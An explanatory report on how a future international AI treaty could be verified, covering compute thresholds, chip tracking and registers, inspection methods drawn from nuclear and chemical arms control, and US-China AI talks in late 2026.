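# Monitoring and record-keeping for AI treaties: how high-risk models and advanced chips could be tracked

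## What an AI treaty would have to check

A treaty on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would be an agreement between states to limit how they build or use the most capable AI systems. Researchers and campaigners have published several proposals, and most of the more complete ones would ban building AI models with more than a certain amount of computation and require licensing or monitoring above a lower amount. No government has signed such a treaty. A state that did sign would want to know whether the others were keeping their word, because a party that cheated could pull ahead of those that complied.

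### Chips, computation and models

To build a modern AI model, a developer has computers repeatedly adjust billions of numbers in a program, using a large store of text, images or other data. This computation is called a training run. The final numbers are the model weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations in it, or FLOP. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) put the most powerful systems of that year at about 10²⁵ FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros, and developers have since exceeded that.

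A laptop doing a trillion operations a second would need about 300,000 years to perform 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers use AI chips, which are processors made for this kind of arithmetic. They run thousands of them together in a data center, a building that supplies the chips with power, cooling and fast connections. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. Ten thousand H100s running at 40 percent of that speed would finish the same computation in about a month. Newer chips are faster, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents. A chip with twice the capacity of an H100 counts as two.

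Treaty designers mostly start from chips, because chips are easier to count than software. Model weights are a file that anyone with access can copy, and no search could prove that every copy had been found. A chip is in one place at a time, costs tens of thousands of dollars and needs electricity. Ten thousand H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study from the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory.

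Very few companies can make such a chip. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces almost all advanced processors. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Record-keeping that began at those factories could cover nearly every new AI chip before it reached a buyer. Even without such records, the research group Epoch AI has estimated the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them.

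Treaty designers worry about what AI systems can do, and chips are only a stand-in for that. Proposals therefore set a compute threshold, an amount of computation or number of chips above which the rules apply. As developers find more efficient methods, the same capability takes less computation, so the threshold has to come down to keep covering it. Koopmanschap and Barten add that with faster chips, and with training methods that tolerate slow connections, a given amount of computation fits into smaller buildings or onto consumer graphics cards, which their own analysis leaves out. A count of chips also doesn't show what the chips are doing, since a data center that serves a chatbot to customers and one that trains a banned model may hold identical machines.

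### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Monitoring means collecting information, such as satellite images, electricity readings or an inspector's count of chips. Verification means using that information to judge whether a party is complying. Enforcement is what other parties do to stop or punish a breach.

Suppose a data center's declared equipment should draw 20 megawatts, but a meter registers 30. Taking that reading is monitoring. Verification is working out whether the extra power is going to hidden chips or a new cooling plant, or whether the meter is faulty. Enforcement is deciding whether to demand an explanation, halt chip deliveries or leave the treaty. Wasil and colleagues say verification should be very likely to detect a breach, and should detect it before the cheater gains a meaningful advantage. They assume throughout that the cheater is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and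 Barten consider physical controls such as cutting a building's power, but they do not specify how states should respond once they find a violation. This is a large omission because a state that expects no response has little reason to fear discovery.

Most arms control begins with a declaration, a party's formal statement of what it holds and where. Checking whether a declaration is correct requires different evidence from checking whether it is complete. If a state declares five data centers containing a total of 200,000 AI chips, inspectors can establish that the declaration is correct by visiting all five and comparing the chips' serial numbers with the declared list. These visits cannot establish that the declaration is complete, because the state could have a sixth data center that it did not declare.

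Checking that a declaration is complete requires information from other sources. If a state declares 200,000 chips but manufacturers' records show that 230,000 entered the country, the state has to show that it sold on or overlooked the other 30,000, or that they broke. Completeness can only be established to a degree, because there is always somewhere left to look. Epoch AI did not match 4.5 million chips in the current world stock to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that analysts could trace many of these, but that about a million would remain unaccounted for.

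### Three tasks

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under control. They derive three tasks from this principle, building on an earlier draft treaty.

One task is to ensure that no monitored facility uses its chips to break the agreement. The chips are kept in known facilities, where inspectors have physical access, tamper-proof cameras record the machines, and instruments measure power use and network traffic. Inspectors can also rerun work the operator has declared and check whether the result matches. If doubt remains, they can switch off hardware and check that it stays off, or, in the extreme case, close the whole facility.

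The treaty body would also track each new chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored facility. By default, it would forbid transfers outside the system, and it would stop production at any factory it could not track. As a last resort, it could halt all manufacture of AI chips, which is feasible only because so few factories make them. Thieves might still take some chips in transit, and small thefts matter more as the threshold falls.

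The remaining task is to find existing chips that are hidden. States would declare most of the existing stock when they joined, and the search would be for whatever they left out. If tracking new chips works, the hidden stock cannot grow, so a thorough search is necessary only at the start.

According to the paper, the measures for monitored and new chips are likely to be sufficient today, but the search for hidden chips is likely to fail first as the threshold falls; satellite detection is already doubtful below about 10,000 H100-equivalents. If that search fails, "the regime monitors only the compute that actors choose to show." The paper also sorts the measures in eight published proposals by task and finds that the proposals give more attention to monitored chips than to new or hidden ones.

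The claim that checking monitored chips and new chips is a solved problem deserves some caution. It relies heavily on the last resorts of closing facilities and halting production, and the analysis sets aside legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles. A government whose economy runs on those data centers would not readily shut them down over an ambiguous reading. The ranking of the tasks seems more reliable than that claim, because inspectors can at least visit a chip they know exists.

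### Ten methods and the access they need

Wasil and colleagues describe ten methods for detecting two violations, an unauthorized data center and an unauthorized training run. They sort the methods by whose cooperation each requires. Five need no permission from the suspected state. Wasil and colleagues call these five national technical means, an arms control term that usually refers to satellites and similar devices, but they also use it to cover tips from insiders. Three methods need the state to admit inspectors. Two need special hardware in the chips, and so the cooperation of the manufacturers. The table lists each method with the task it would mainly serve, though several would help with more than one.

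| Method | What it needs | Main task |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial imagery | No access | Find hidden chips |
| Whistleblowers | No access | Find hidden chips |
| Energy monitoring | No access | Find hidden chips |
| Customs data | No access | Track new chips |
| Financial intelligence | No access | Track new chips |
| Data center inspections | Access | Watch monitored chips |
| Chip factory inspections | Access | Track new chips |
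| AI developer inspections | Access | Watch monitored chips |
| Chip location tracking | Special hardware | Track new chips |
| Automatic reports from chips | Special hardware | Watch monitored chips |

The search for hidden chips depends almost wholly on methods that need no access to the site, since a state will not invite inspectors to a place it is concealing. Other fields have long used these methods. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programs, uses satellite images to plan its visits. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that their information brings in, and one case against the bank Merrill Lynch ended in a $415 million settlement and $83 million in awards. Whistleblowing would be harder under an AI treaty because a state with a secret data center can cut its staff off from outsiders, so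 one proposal is to interview staff regularly in person.

A state could evade each of these methods. It could put a data center underground and pump its heat into a large body of water, buy chips through shell companies, or make its own, which would leave no customs record. Wasil and colleagues reply that several imperfect methods can cover one another's gaps. How much this helps depends on whether the gaps are independent. If satellites and energy monitoring each independently miss 30 percent of hidden sites, only 9 percent will escape both. But a data center buried beside a power station might escape both, in which case the second method adds very little.

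Researchers disagree even about whether access is needed. Wasil and colleagues class energy monitoring as possible without consent, partly because spies could obtain data from the electricity grid, whereas Koopmanschap and Barten list it as requiring the utility's help.

Inspectors who get into a data center can count the machines and check their type. To learn whether the machines had been used for a forbidden training run, they would probably need chips that log their activity. That requires rules on chip design, and the hardware methods still need research and are unproven in practice. Inspectors' access alone is therefore more useful for detecting an unauthorized data center than an unauthorized training run.

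### Checks within a state and between states

Writers on AI treaties often borrow from nuclear inspections without saying which kind they mean. Panda and McKeon, who both have backgrounds in nuclear weapons policy, distinguish two kinds in *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026). The first takes place within a state. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) examines a country's civilian nuclear industry, mainly to detect in good time whether anyone has diverted enough material to matter for a weapon. The second is arms control between states, in which the parties to an agreement judge whether each other's behavior fits the limits they negotiated. Arms control checks have no standard form. Those under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which eliminated a class of American and Soviet missiles, were extremely intrusive, while the monitoring system of the nuclear test ban treaty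 works entirely from a distance.

A check within a state might mean inspectors visiting company data centers to confirm that commercial chips are used only for permitted work. A check between states would mean the United States verifying that China had no secret training program, and China verifying the same about the United States. The two kinds of check need different methods because a government can use police powers, tax files and grid records to find chips that a company is hiding, but it controls those same tools when it is hiding chips from another state.

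Koopmanschap and Barten say they do not cover how the United States and China would each confirm that the other was enforcing the rules at home. Better sensors may not solve this problem. Panda and McKeon argue that the main obstacles to strong nuclear verification were political, both domestic and international, and they expect the same for AI.

### Where governments stood in late 2026

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI risks, but on much looser terms than a treaty. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reported that the White House named the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred term, and that its fact sheet did not define an incident.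 China's commerce ministry said a first conversation had already taken place as part of that month's trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The next round was due in November.

On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out what the American side expected to discuss. The list in ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) includes ways to test advanced models before release and keep human judgment in command. A week later, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the governments had still not announced a separate date for the exchange or said publicly who would staff the incident channel.

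Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI security risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, ed., 2026). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither account mentions verification or a separate session of the dialogue, and neither makes clear whether officials held the November exchange.

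Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, by 28 November, neither side had explained how the military understanding would work. The methods in the table would be of little use for checking it, because counting chips and metering electricity do not show what part a person played in a decision to strike.

Some in Washington openly resist going much further. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", in a post that Stan quoted. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centers that Chinese firms rent. A treaty based on counting chips would require the two governments to exchange records of the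 same hardware. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

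## What sixty years of arms control inspections show

Most evidence on how states check one another comes from treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Inspectors under those treaties worked largely with lists, serial numbers, seals and tape measures.

### Lists and serial numbers

START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, covered long-range missiles and bombers. According to the Arms Control Association's *START I at a Glance*, each side had to give the other a complete list of these weapons every six months, including their locations and diagrams of the bases, factories and stores that held them. It also had to report any change soon after it happened. New START, the successor treaty of 2010, gave every missile and heavy bomber its own number. Each side could carry out 18 inspections a year, ten at sites with deployed weapons and eight at sites with only non-deployed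 ones, according to a US State Department fact sheet (2010).

These parts depended on one another. Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuel missile left the factory, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, and the notice included the missile's number. American analysts could add the missile to their list, follow it through later notices to a base, and have an inspector read the number there. A missile whose number was not on any list would have shown that the declaration was false.

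Baker (2023) points out in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that a detailed declaration is also much easier to disprove than a national total. If a government declares how many missiles each base holds, a visit to a single base can reveal a lie, whereas disproving a total requires the other side to know about most of the bases.

By February 2023, the United States and Russia had exchanged 25,449 notices and carried out 328 inspections, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023). That is about 78 notices for each inspection.

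### Living beside the factory

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the longer-range SS-25. A plant at Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25. Their first stages looked alike, and both missiles left the plant by rail in similar canisters. The second stage was 2.87 meters long on the SS-20 and 3.07 meters on the SS-25. The On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, part of an official American history, describes the arrangement that negotiators based on this 20-centimeter difference.

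Each side could keep up to 30 inspectors living outside one missile plant in the other's territory for up to 13 years, but they could not go inside. According to the On-Site Inspection Agency's *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*, the Americans at Votkinsk patrolled a 4.7-kilometer perimeter and watched every vehicle and railcar that came out. If a railcar was large and heavy enough to hold a banned missile, they could weigh it, measure it and use X-rays to find the length of the missile's second stage. Eight times a year, they could pick a missile and look inside its open canister.

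The Soviet inspectors lived near a rocket motor plant in Magna, Utah, which the United States offered to make the inspections reciprocal. According to the On-Site Inspection Agency, 400 to 500 vehicles passed through the plant's gates each week, and the inspectors checked large cargo with a tape and a measuring rod. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported 28 American television cameras at Votkinsk and four Soviet ones at Magna.

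The X-ray scanner, CargoScan, caused the most serious dispute. American technicians finished installing it only in January 1990, 18 months after the first inspectors arrived. Soviet officials then objected to its safety procedures, its operating rules and the storage of its magnetic tapes. On 1 March they brought out a railcar containing a missile and would not let the Americans scan it. The Americans kept the railcar under observation for eight days. The Soviets then opened the missile's canister for a visual check, took the railcar away, and sent out two more that the inspectors could measure by hand but not scan.

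The American secretary of state protested formally, and experts from both countries spent five days at the plant. Scanning began by the end of March, according to the On-Site Inspection Agency. By then the inspectors had worked for about 20 months without the scanner, which the American government considered critical. Opening canisters partly made up for its absence. Reciprocity probably helped too, since each government had inspectors at the other's plant gate and stood to lose them.

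Away from the factories, each side could make 20 short-notice visits a year to declared missile sites, and both used their full quota in the first three years. The host had to get a team of up to ten inspectors to the site within nine hours. Some Soviet bases had switched from SS-20s to SS-25s, and the Americans worried that an SS-25 canister might hide an SS-20. The On-Site Inspection Agency's *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes how inspectors used neutron readings to tell the two apart. An SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 carried one, so their canisters gave off different patterns of neutrons. In the summer of 1989 an American team took reference readings from both types. Later teams compared each canister with the reference, and the Soviets had to open any that differed by more than 50 percent. The inspectors could have one more canister opened at random,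 whatever the readings.

### Seals, cameras and routine visits

The IAEA keeps accounts of uranium and plutonium, because both have lawful uses in power stations and finding them does not by itself show a violation. Each state reports the nuclear material at its declared facilities, and inspectors count, weigh and sample it. According to Baker, the agency aims to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", its estimate of the amount needed for one bomb, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium. Inspectors visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material, so that they would discover a loss before anyone could finish a weapon. Critics think the quantities are two to eight times too large.

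Recounting all the material at each visit would be slow and, in radioactive areas, dangerous. Inspectors therefore put tamper-evident seals on material they have already counted, or leave cameras running. If the seal is intact at the next visit and the recording shows that nobody touched the container, inspectors can rely on the earlier count. Each seal has features that are hard to copy, because a state could otherwise break it and substitute a duplicate.

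Inspectors also check random samples. For the most sensitive material, the IAEA wants at least a 90 percent chance of detecting a diversion. Suppose someone has tampered with 50 of the 1,000 containers in a store. Inspectors who test 45 at random have about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one of the 50. If only ten had been tampered with, inspectors would have to test about 205 for the same chance.

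No state is known to have tried to take a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under these safeguards. The safeguards may have deterred this, but several states that wanted a bomb built secret facilities instead.

### Places that nobody declared

Iraq came close to making nuclear weapons around 1990 while IAEA inspectors were visiting its declared sites. Some of the secret work took place in adjacent buildings. The standard agreement gave inspectors very little power to look beyond declared facilities, partly because its negotiators had assumed that national intelligence agencies would find and report any secret ones.

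After the Gulf War exposed Iraq's program in 1991, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that lets inspectors visit almost any location in a state that accepts it. Inspectors can wipe surfaces and have a laboratory test the cloth for traces of nuclear material. They found processed uranium this way at three suspected sites in Iran, and the government struggled to explain it. But the agency rarely identifies suspicious sites by itself, and Baker concludes that tips from national intelligence services appear irreplaceable.

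Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, members declare their stocks and relevant chemical plants to the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which has about 100 inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can request a "challenge inspection" of an undeclared site. In practice, governments are reluctant to do so. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, observes that formal challenges go unused when a great power backs the suspected violator. The comprehensive nuclear test ban, which is still not in force, would make inspections harder to obtain by requiring 30 of the 51 members of its executive council to approve each one.

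### Who does the inspecting

Andersson Sundén and colleagues used a database at Uppsala University in Sweden to compare 99 mechanisms for checking compliance in 33 treaties dating from 1959 to 2015. In two-party treaties, the parties inspect each other 95 percent of the time. An institution supplies the inspectors 47.4 percent of the time in treaties with more members, compared with 4.9 percent in two-party treaties. Two governments can arrange visits to each other, but a hundred would find that very hard. Rivals also find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political.

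The divide is sharper for satellite clauses, which appear only in two-party treaties. Ten clauses in the data forbid interference with national technical means, such as satellites, and seven forbid hiding things from them. Institutions use remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of states that inspect each other. For example, the IAEA uses cameras, and the test ban organization has a network of 337 monitoring facilities.

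For a multilateral AI treaty, Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new inspectorate with three layers:

- A global monitoring network would continuously collect power-grid data, chip export records, patterns of cloud use and whatever measurements operators volunteered.
- Inspectors would visit the largest facilities routinely, and other sites after an anomaly or a request from a member state.
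- Certain anomalies in computing would set off a challenge inspection automatically, so that no government would have to make the accusation.

The automatic challenge is the most original part of the proposal, and it addresses a weakness of the chemical weapons system. Politics would still matter, because governments would first have to agree which readings count as an anomaly, and a state with something to hide would argue for a high threshold. The proposal leaves setting that threshold to later work. A cheater could also decline to volunteer measurements. The Uppsala figures cover only what negotiators wrote into treaties, so they cannot show which mechanisms caught violators.

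A second study using the same database suggests that a treaty with many members would have weaker checks. Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on features such as the number of mechanisms, the depth of access and whether inspections are automatic. The highest scores went to START I (58.69), New START (56.84) and the INF Treaty (53.74). Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points more on average, but the Biological Weapons Convention scored only 18.82, although few weapons are more dangerous. Wan and colleagues think political conditions explain such exceptions better than danger does, because Washington and Moscow had equal reason and equal ability to demand access. They chose the weights themselves, and different weights would move some treaties up or down. They expect reporting duties for advanced AI models to be feasible,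 but deep access to systems and training data to be much harder to obtain.

### How well it worked

Baker reviewed the history of nuclear inspections and found "zero known major failures" in the strongest system of each type: IAEA safeguards with the Additional Protocol, the INF and START systems, and the sensor network for nuclear tests, which detected all six of North Korea's known explosions.

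Most of the known cheating, which Baker reports in full, took place under weaker systems. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built secret nuclear facilities under the older safeguards without inspectors noticing. Israel bombed the Syrian site years before the IAEA concluded that it had very likely been a reactor. So the claim of success applies to systems that governments had repaired after a failure.

The record also rests on very few tests. Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapon while under the Additional Protocol, and inspectors did detect undeclared activity there, though not its details. If three states tried to cheat, a system that catches only half of all cheats would still catch all three one time in eight. Any state that cheated successfully would also be missing from the record. Baker replies that most states with a new bomb want others to know about it, and that old programs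 tend to come to light when leadership changes. This is reasonable for nuclear weapons but less reassuring for AI, since a state could use a secret model for years without announcing it.

Russia's breach of the INF Treaty is a difficult case because on-site inspections had ended before the United States detected it. The resident inspectors left Votkinsk and Magna on 31 May 2001, when their rights under the treaty expired, according to *Making the World Safer*, from DTRA, the US defense agency responsible for such inspections. In 2014, the United States accused Russia of secretly developing and testing a banned missile. Baker tentatively judges American monitoring to have been adequate, but by then it relied on satellites and other intelligence. The treaty still lapsed on 2 August 2019, after an American withdrawal that the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate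 Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) attributes largely to Russia's noncompliance.

In North Korea, too, inspectors found a problem that diplomacy did not resolve. Their initial inspections showed that the country had processed more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea later left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons.

New START had the second-highest score of the 31 agreements, yet Russia openly refused inspections and then suspended its participation. The two governments had paused visits in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and when Washington tried to resume them in August 2022, Moscow exempted all its facilities. That September Russia declared 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit, and American inspectors could not check the count on site. It suspended its participation in February 2023 and stopped sending the required data and notices, as the US State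 Department (2025) recorded, but maintained that it would respect the limits. The treaty expired in February 2026, which left the two countries without a limit on their long-range weapons for the first time in decades, as Lewis and Stein (2026) noted in *(Just Like) New START is Over*. In late September the Kremlin was still complaining that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday", according to DeCamp (2026) in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*.

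### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some tremors. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, but the United States wanted seven. The talks failed, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the only kind that required such visits.

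Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could tolerate, not findings from seismology. If, hypothetically, instruments registered 70 doubtful tremors a year and five were secret tests, seven random inspections would have about a 42 percent chance of reaching at least one test, and three would have about a 20 percent chance. No calculation can settle whether 42 percent is enough. Daley acknowledges that the two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty wording, so the gap between three and seven may not have caused the talks to fail by itself.

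Opponents of a test ban also used technical doubt to argue their case. A state can muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, but how well this would work depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and leaks. Opponents made the assumptions that most favored a cheater and said that any remaining possibility of evasion ruled out a treaty. Supporters stressed how difficult such evasion would be and the consequences of being caught.

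Daley expects the same quarrel over any limit on AI training. Governments would have to decide how large a hidden training run inspectors must be able to find, how reliably and how soon. Daley also describes a feedback loop in which a state that fears spying restricts access, leaving more doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents of the treaty cite that doubt to demand stricter checks, which need more access and so increase the fear of spying.

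To slow the loop, Daley proposes that experts from both sides test monitoring methods together before governments harden their positions. Scientists did this for the comprehensive test ban, but it took them two decades. Everyone would agree in advance on the assumptions about cheating used in the tests, so that opponents of a deal could not think up a new way to cheat each time one came close. Panda and McKeon, writing about nuclear arms control, similarly warn against designing verification around the worst case.

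### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

At Votkinsk, a legal missile differed from an illegal one by 20 centimeters of metal. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* contrasts measuring these missiles with confirming how an AI model will behave. Andersson Sundén and colleagues compare AI with sarin, a nerve agent that they say has no civilian use, whereas the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, rejects the arms control approach because it considers AI a general-purpose capability, which methods of counting and capping were never meant to control.

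Like AI, nuclear technology has civilian uses, which is why the IAEA keeps accounts of nuclear material. Centrifuges that make reactor fuel can be rearranged to make bomb material. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec therefore goes through the agency's tools one by one to see which could carry over to AI. Daley places large groups of AI chips somewhere between missile silos, which are easy to see and serve one purpose, and fermenters, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons.

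Inspectors can measure how enriched a sample of uranium is, but they cannot take a comparable measurement from a chip unless it is designed to provide one. Baker accepts this and would rely on chips that log their own activity. Baker argues that if developers can make such checks secure, affordable and protective of secrets, the remaining obstacles would be no worse than those that nuclear negotiators overcame. Cryptography may help protect secrets. Lawfare describes methods by which one party can prove a result about its data without revealing the data.

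AI treaties also differ from past arms control in what the parties want. Some missile treaties rested partly on both sides accepting that they were equally vulnerable. A state that expects a lead in AI to bring a lasting monopoly has no such reason to hold back, as Daley points out, and better inspections would not create one.

Staffing would be difficult too. Inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. The OPCW also limits its inspectors to seven years, so it keeps losing experienced staff. This problem looks easier to solve than the others. Paying 100 inspectors $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, which is less than the price of 10,000 H100 chips but two-thirds of what the IAEA spent on verification in 2022. Many inspection jobs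 also don't need a top engineer. At Votkinsk, a contractor supplied technicians, linguists and cooks who worked under a few military officers, and the nurse also took 12-hour shifts watching the gate.

The speed of AI development is harder to deal with. The inspection rules in the Chemical Weapons Convention have largely held since 1997 because the weapons have changed little. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months. An inspectorate would therefore have to revise its methods constantly. Arms control treaties did have ways to revise theirs. The INF Treaty set up a joint commission in Geneva, and in December 1989 the two sides signed a detailed agreement on procedures, which changed the length of cargo that Soviet inspectors could stop in Utah from 3.68 to 3.25 meters. But those talks took 18 months, even though the designs of the two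 missiles involved were already fixed.

Baker recommends starting with a limited system that is easy to extend, since all the strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union tried inspections on intermediate-range missiles before applying them to long-range ones. The IAEA began with research reactors and later expanded to cover every nuclear facility in a state. It gained broad powers to look for secret sites only after Iraq had nearly built a bomb, more than 20 years after the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature.

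## A chip register checked by random inspection: Shavit's 2023 design

Baker's plan for AI inspections relies on chips that log their own activity. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit had set out an early design for such a system in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chinchilla was a language model that DeepMind trained with about 6 × 10²³ FLOP.

Shavit's design is meant to let governments confirm that nobody has used a large number of AI chips for a training run that broke agreed rules. Consumer devices would be exempt, and developers would not have to hand over their models or data. The proposal leaves several technical problems for others to solve before anyone could build the system.

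### Fingerprints, training records and a register

A large model's weights do not fit on one chip, so each chip in a training run holds a share of them. In Shavit's design, the chip's firmware, or built-in software, would occasionally save a hash of the weights in its memory. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard procedure calculates from a file. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the weights, so the chip would keep a trace of the training without exposing the model.

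Developers would keep a record of each training run. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, list what it must contain: the data, the settings, the starting point for any random choices, and copies of the weights saved at intervals. With this record, someone else could repeat the run. A chip register would show who owned each chip, so that inspectors could choose chips at random and know whom to ask for them.

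Suppose a developer uses 1,000 chips for a forbidden run and inspectors later pick one of them. They check its serial number against the register, look for signs of tampering and read the stored fingerprints. The developer must then produce a training record that accounts for those fingerprints. An honest record would reveal the forbidden run, while a false one would have to include weights that give exactly the same fingerprints and match the results when inspectors reran parts of the training. Curtis and Wyckoff, who summarized the design, point out that refusing to cooperate would itself be grounds for suspicion, as it is at a nuclear site.

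Without the fingerprints, a developer could leave a training run out of its records and nobody would know to ask about it. It could also train on chips that inspectors had never heard of if there were no register.

### What a register entry holds

Later writers worked out the register in more detail. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a register that would record each chip's serial number, location, declared use, ownership history and every transfer, starting at the factory. Jones (2024) gives the fullest account in *OHGOOD*, which describes an international nonprofit that would run the register. Jones's register would also record who really controls each buyer, since a company could otherwise hide behind a shell firm. It would also list customers who rent chips, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which have rented much of their computing capacity from cloud companies.

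Jones covers manufacture, sales, rentals and losses. The register also needs entries for installation and repair, because an inspector has to be able to find a particular chip on a particular day.

| Event | What the register needs | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Identifier, chip model, first owner | The chip never enters the count |
| Sale | Buyer's confirmation, buyer's true owners, date | A seller reports selling chips that it kept |
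| Installation | Data center and position inside it | Inspectors cannot find the chip |
| Repair | Where the chip went and what replaced it | A removed chip stays out of sight |
| Resale | The same details as a first sale | The recorded owner no longer has the chip |
| Destruction or loss | Proof, and an inquiry if many chips are involved | A "broken" chip goes on working elsewhere |

Owners would have about a week to report a sale or rental. An inspector who could not find a chip might therefore be unable to tell whether the owner had diverted it or had recently sold it and not yet reported the sale. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes holding the latest recorded owner responsible for any missing chip, which would give sellers a reason to make sure buyers register.

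A chip owner could use repairs to hide a slow diversion. At the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in the United States, technicians replaced about 0.45 percent of 1,056 AI chips a year because of faults, according to a study that Avellar and Grunewald (2026) cite in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. At that rate, the owner of 100,000 chips would replace about 450 a year. Inspectors would need to see the failed chips, because otherwise the owner could divert a few hundred working ones each year by reporting them as failed.

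Jones also suggests a deposit. The manufacturer would pay, say, 5 percent of a new chip's price, and the register would return the money in five yearly payments to whoever owned the chip at the time. On a $40,000 chip, that comes to $400 a year. An owner who wanted the money would have to keep the entry up to date, and inspectors would treat an unclaimed payment as a warning sign. This might work well on companies, but a government hiding chips would readily give up $400 a year for each one.

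Some chips might never enter the register. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) call newly made unregistered chips "ghost chips" and consider them unlikely, because a secret factory would struggle to make anything close to the best chips. The millions of chips sold before the register began are a bigger gap.

### How many chips to check

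Inspectors could not check millions of chips one by one, but they could check a random sample. If d of N registered chips are missing, each random check has a d/N chance of selecting a missing one. The chance that n checks all find nothing wrong is about (1 − d/N)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one missing chip is about 1 − (1 − d/N)ⁿ.

If 1,000 of 100,000 chips are missing, each random check has a 99 percent chance of finding the chip in its place. The chance of this happening 300 times in a row is about 5 percent, so 300 checks give about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one chip missing. If only 100 chips are missing, inspectors need about 3,000 checks for the same result. As a rule of thumb, the number of checks needed for a 95 percent chance is three times the total number of chips divided by the number missing.

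The same arithmetic applies to chips that are where they should be but were used in a forbidden run. If 1,000 of the 100,000 chips hold fingerprints from such a run, 300 checks have a 95 percent chance of including at least one.

The speed of inspection also matters. At 50 checks a month, inspectors would complete 300 in six months. A thousand missing H100s would need almost ten months to perform 10²⁵ FLOP at the speed assumed earlier, so inspectors would probably discover that a chip was missing before the run finished. Ten thousand missing chips could finish the run in a month. But if the register still listed 100,000 chips, one in ten would be missing, and that month's 50 checks would almost certainly reveal at least one missing chip.

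A fixed number of missing chips is harder to detect in a larger register. If one register listed all of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips and 10,000 were missing, inspectors would need about 6,000 checks for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip.

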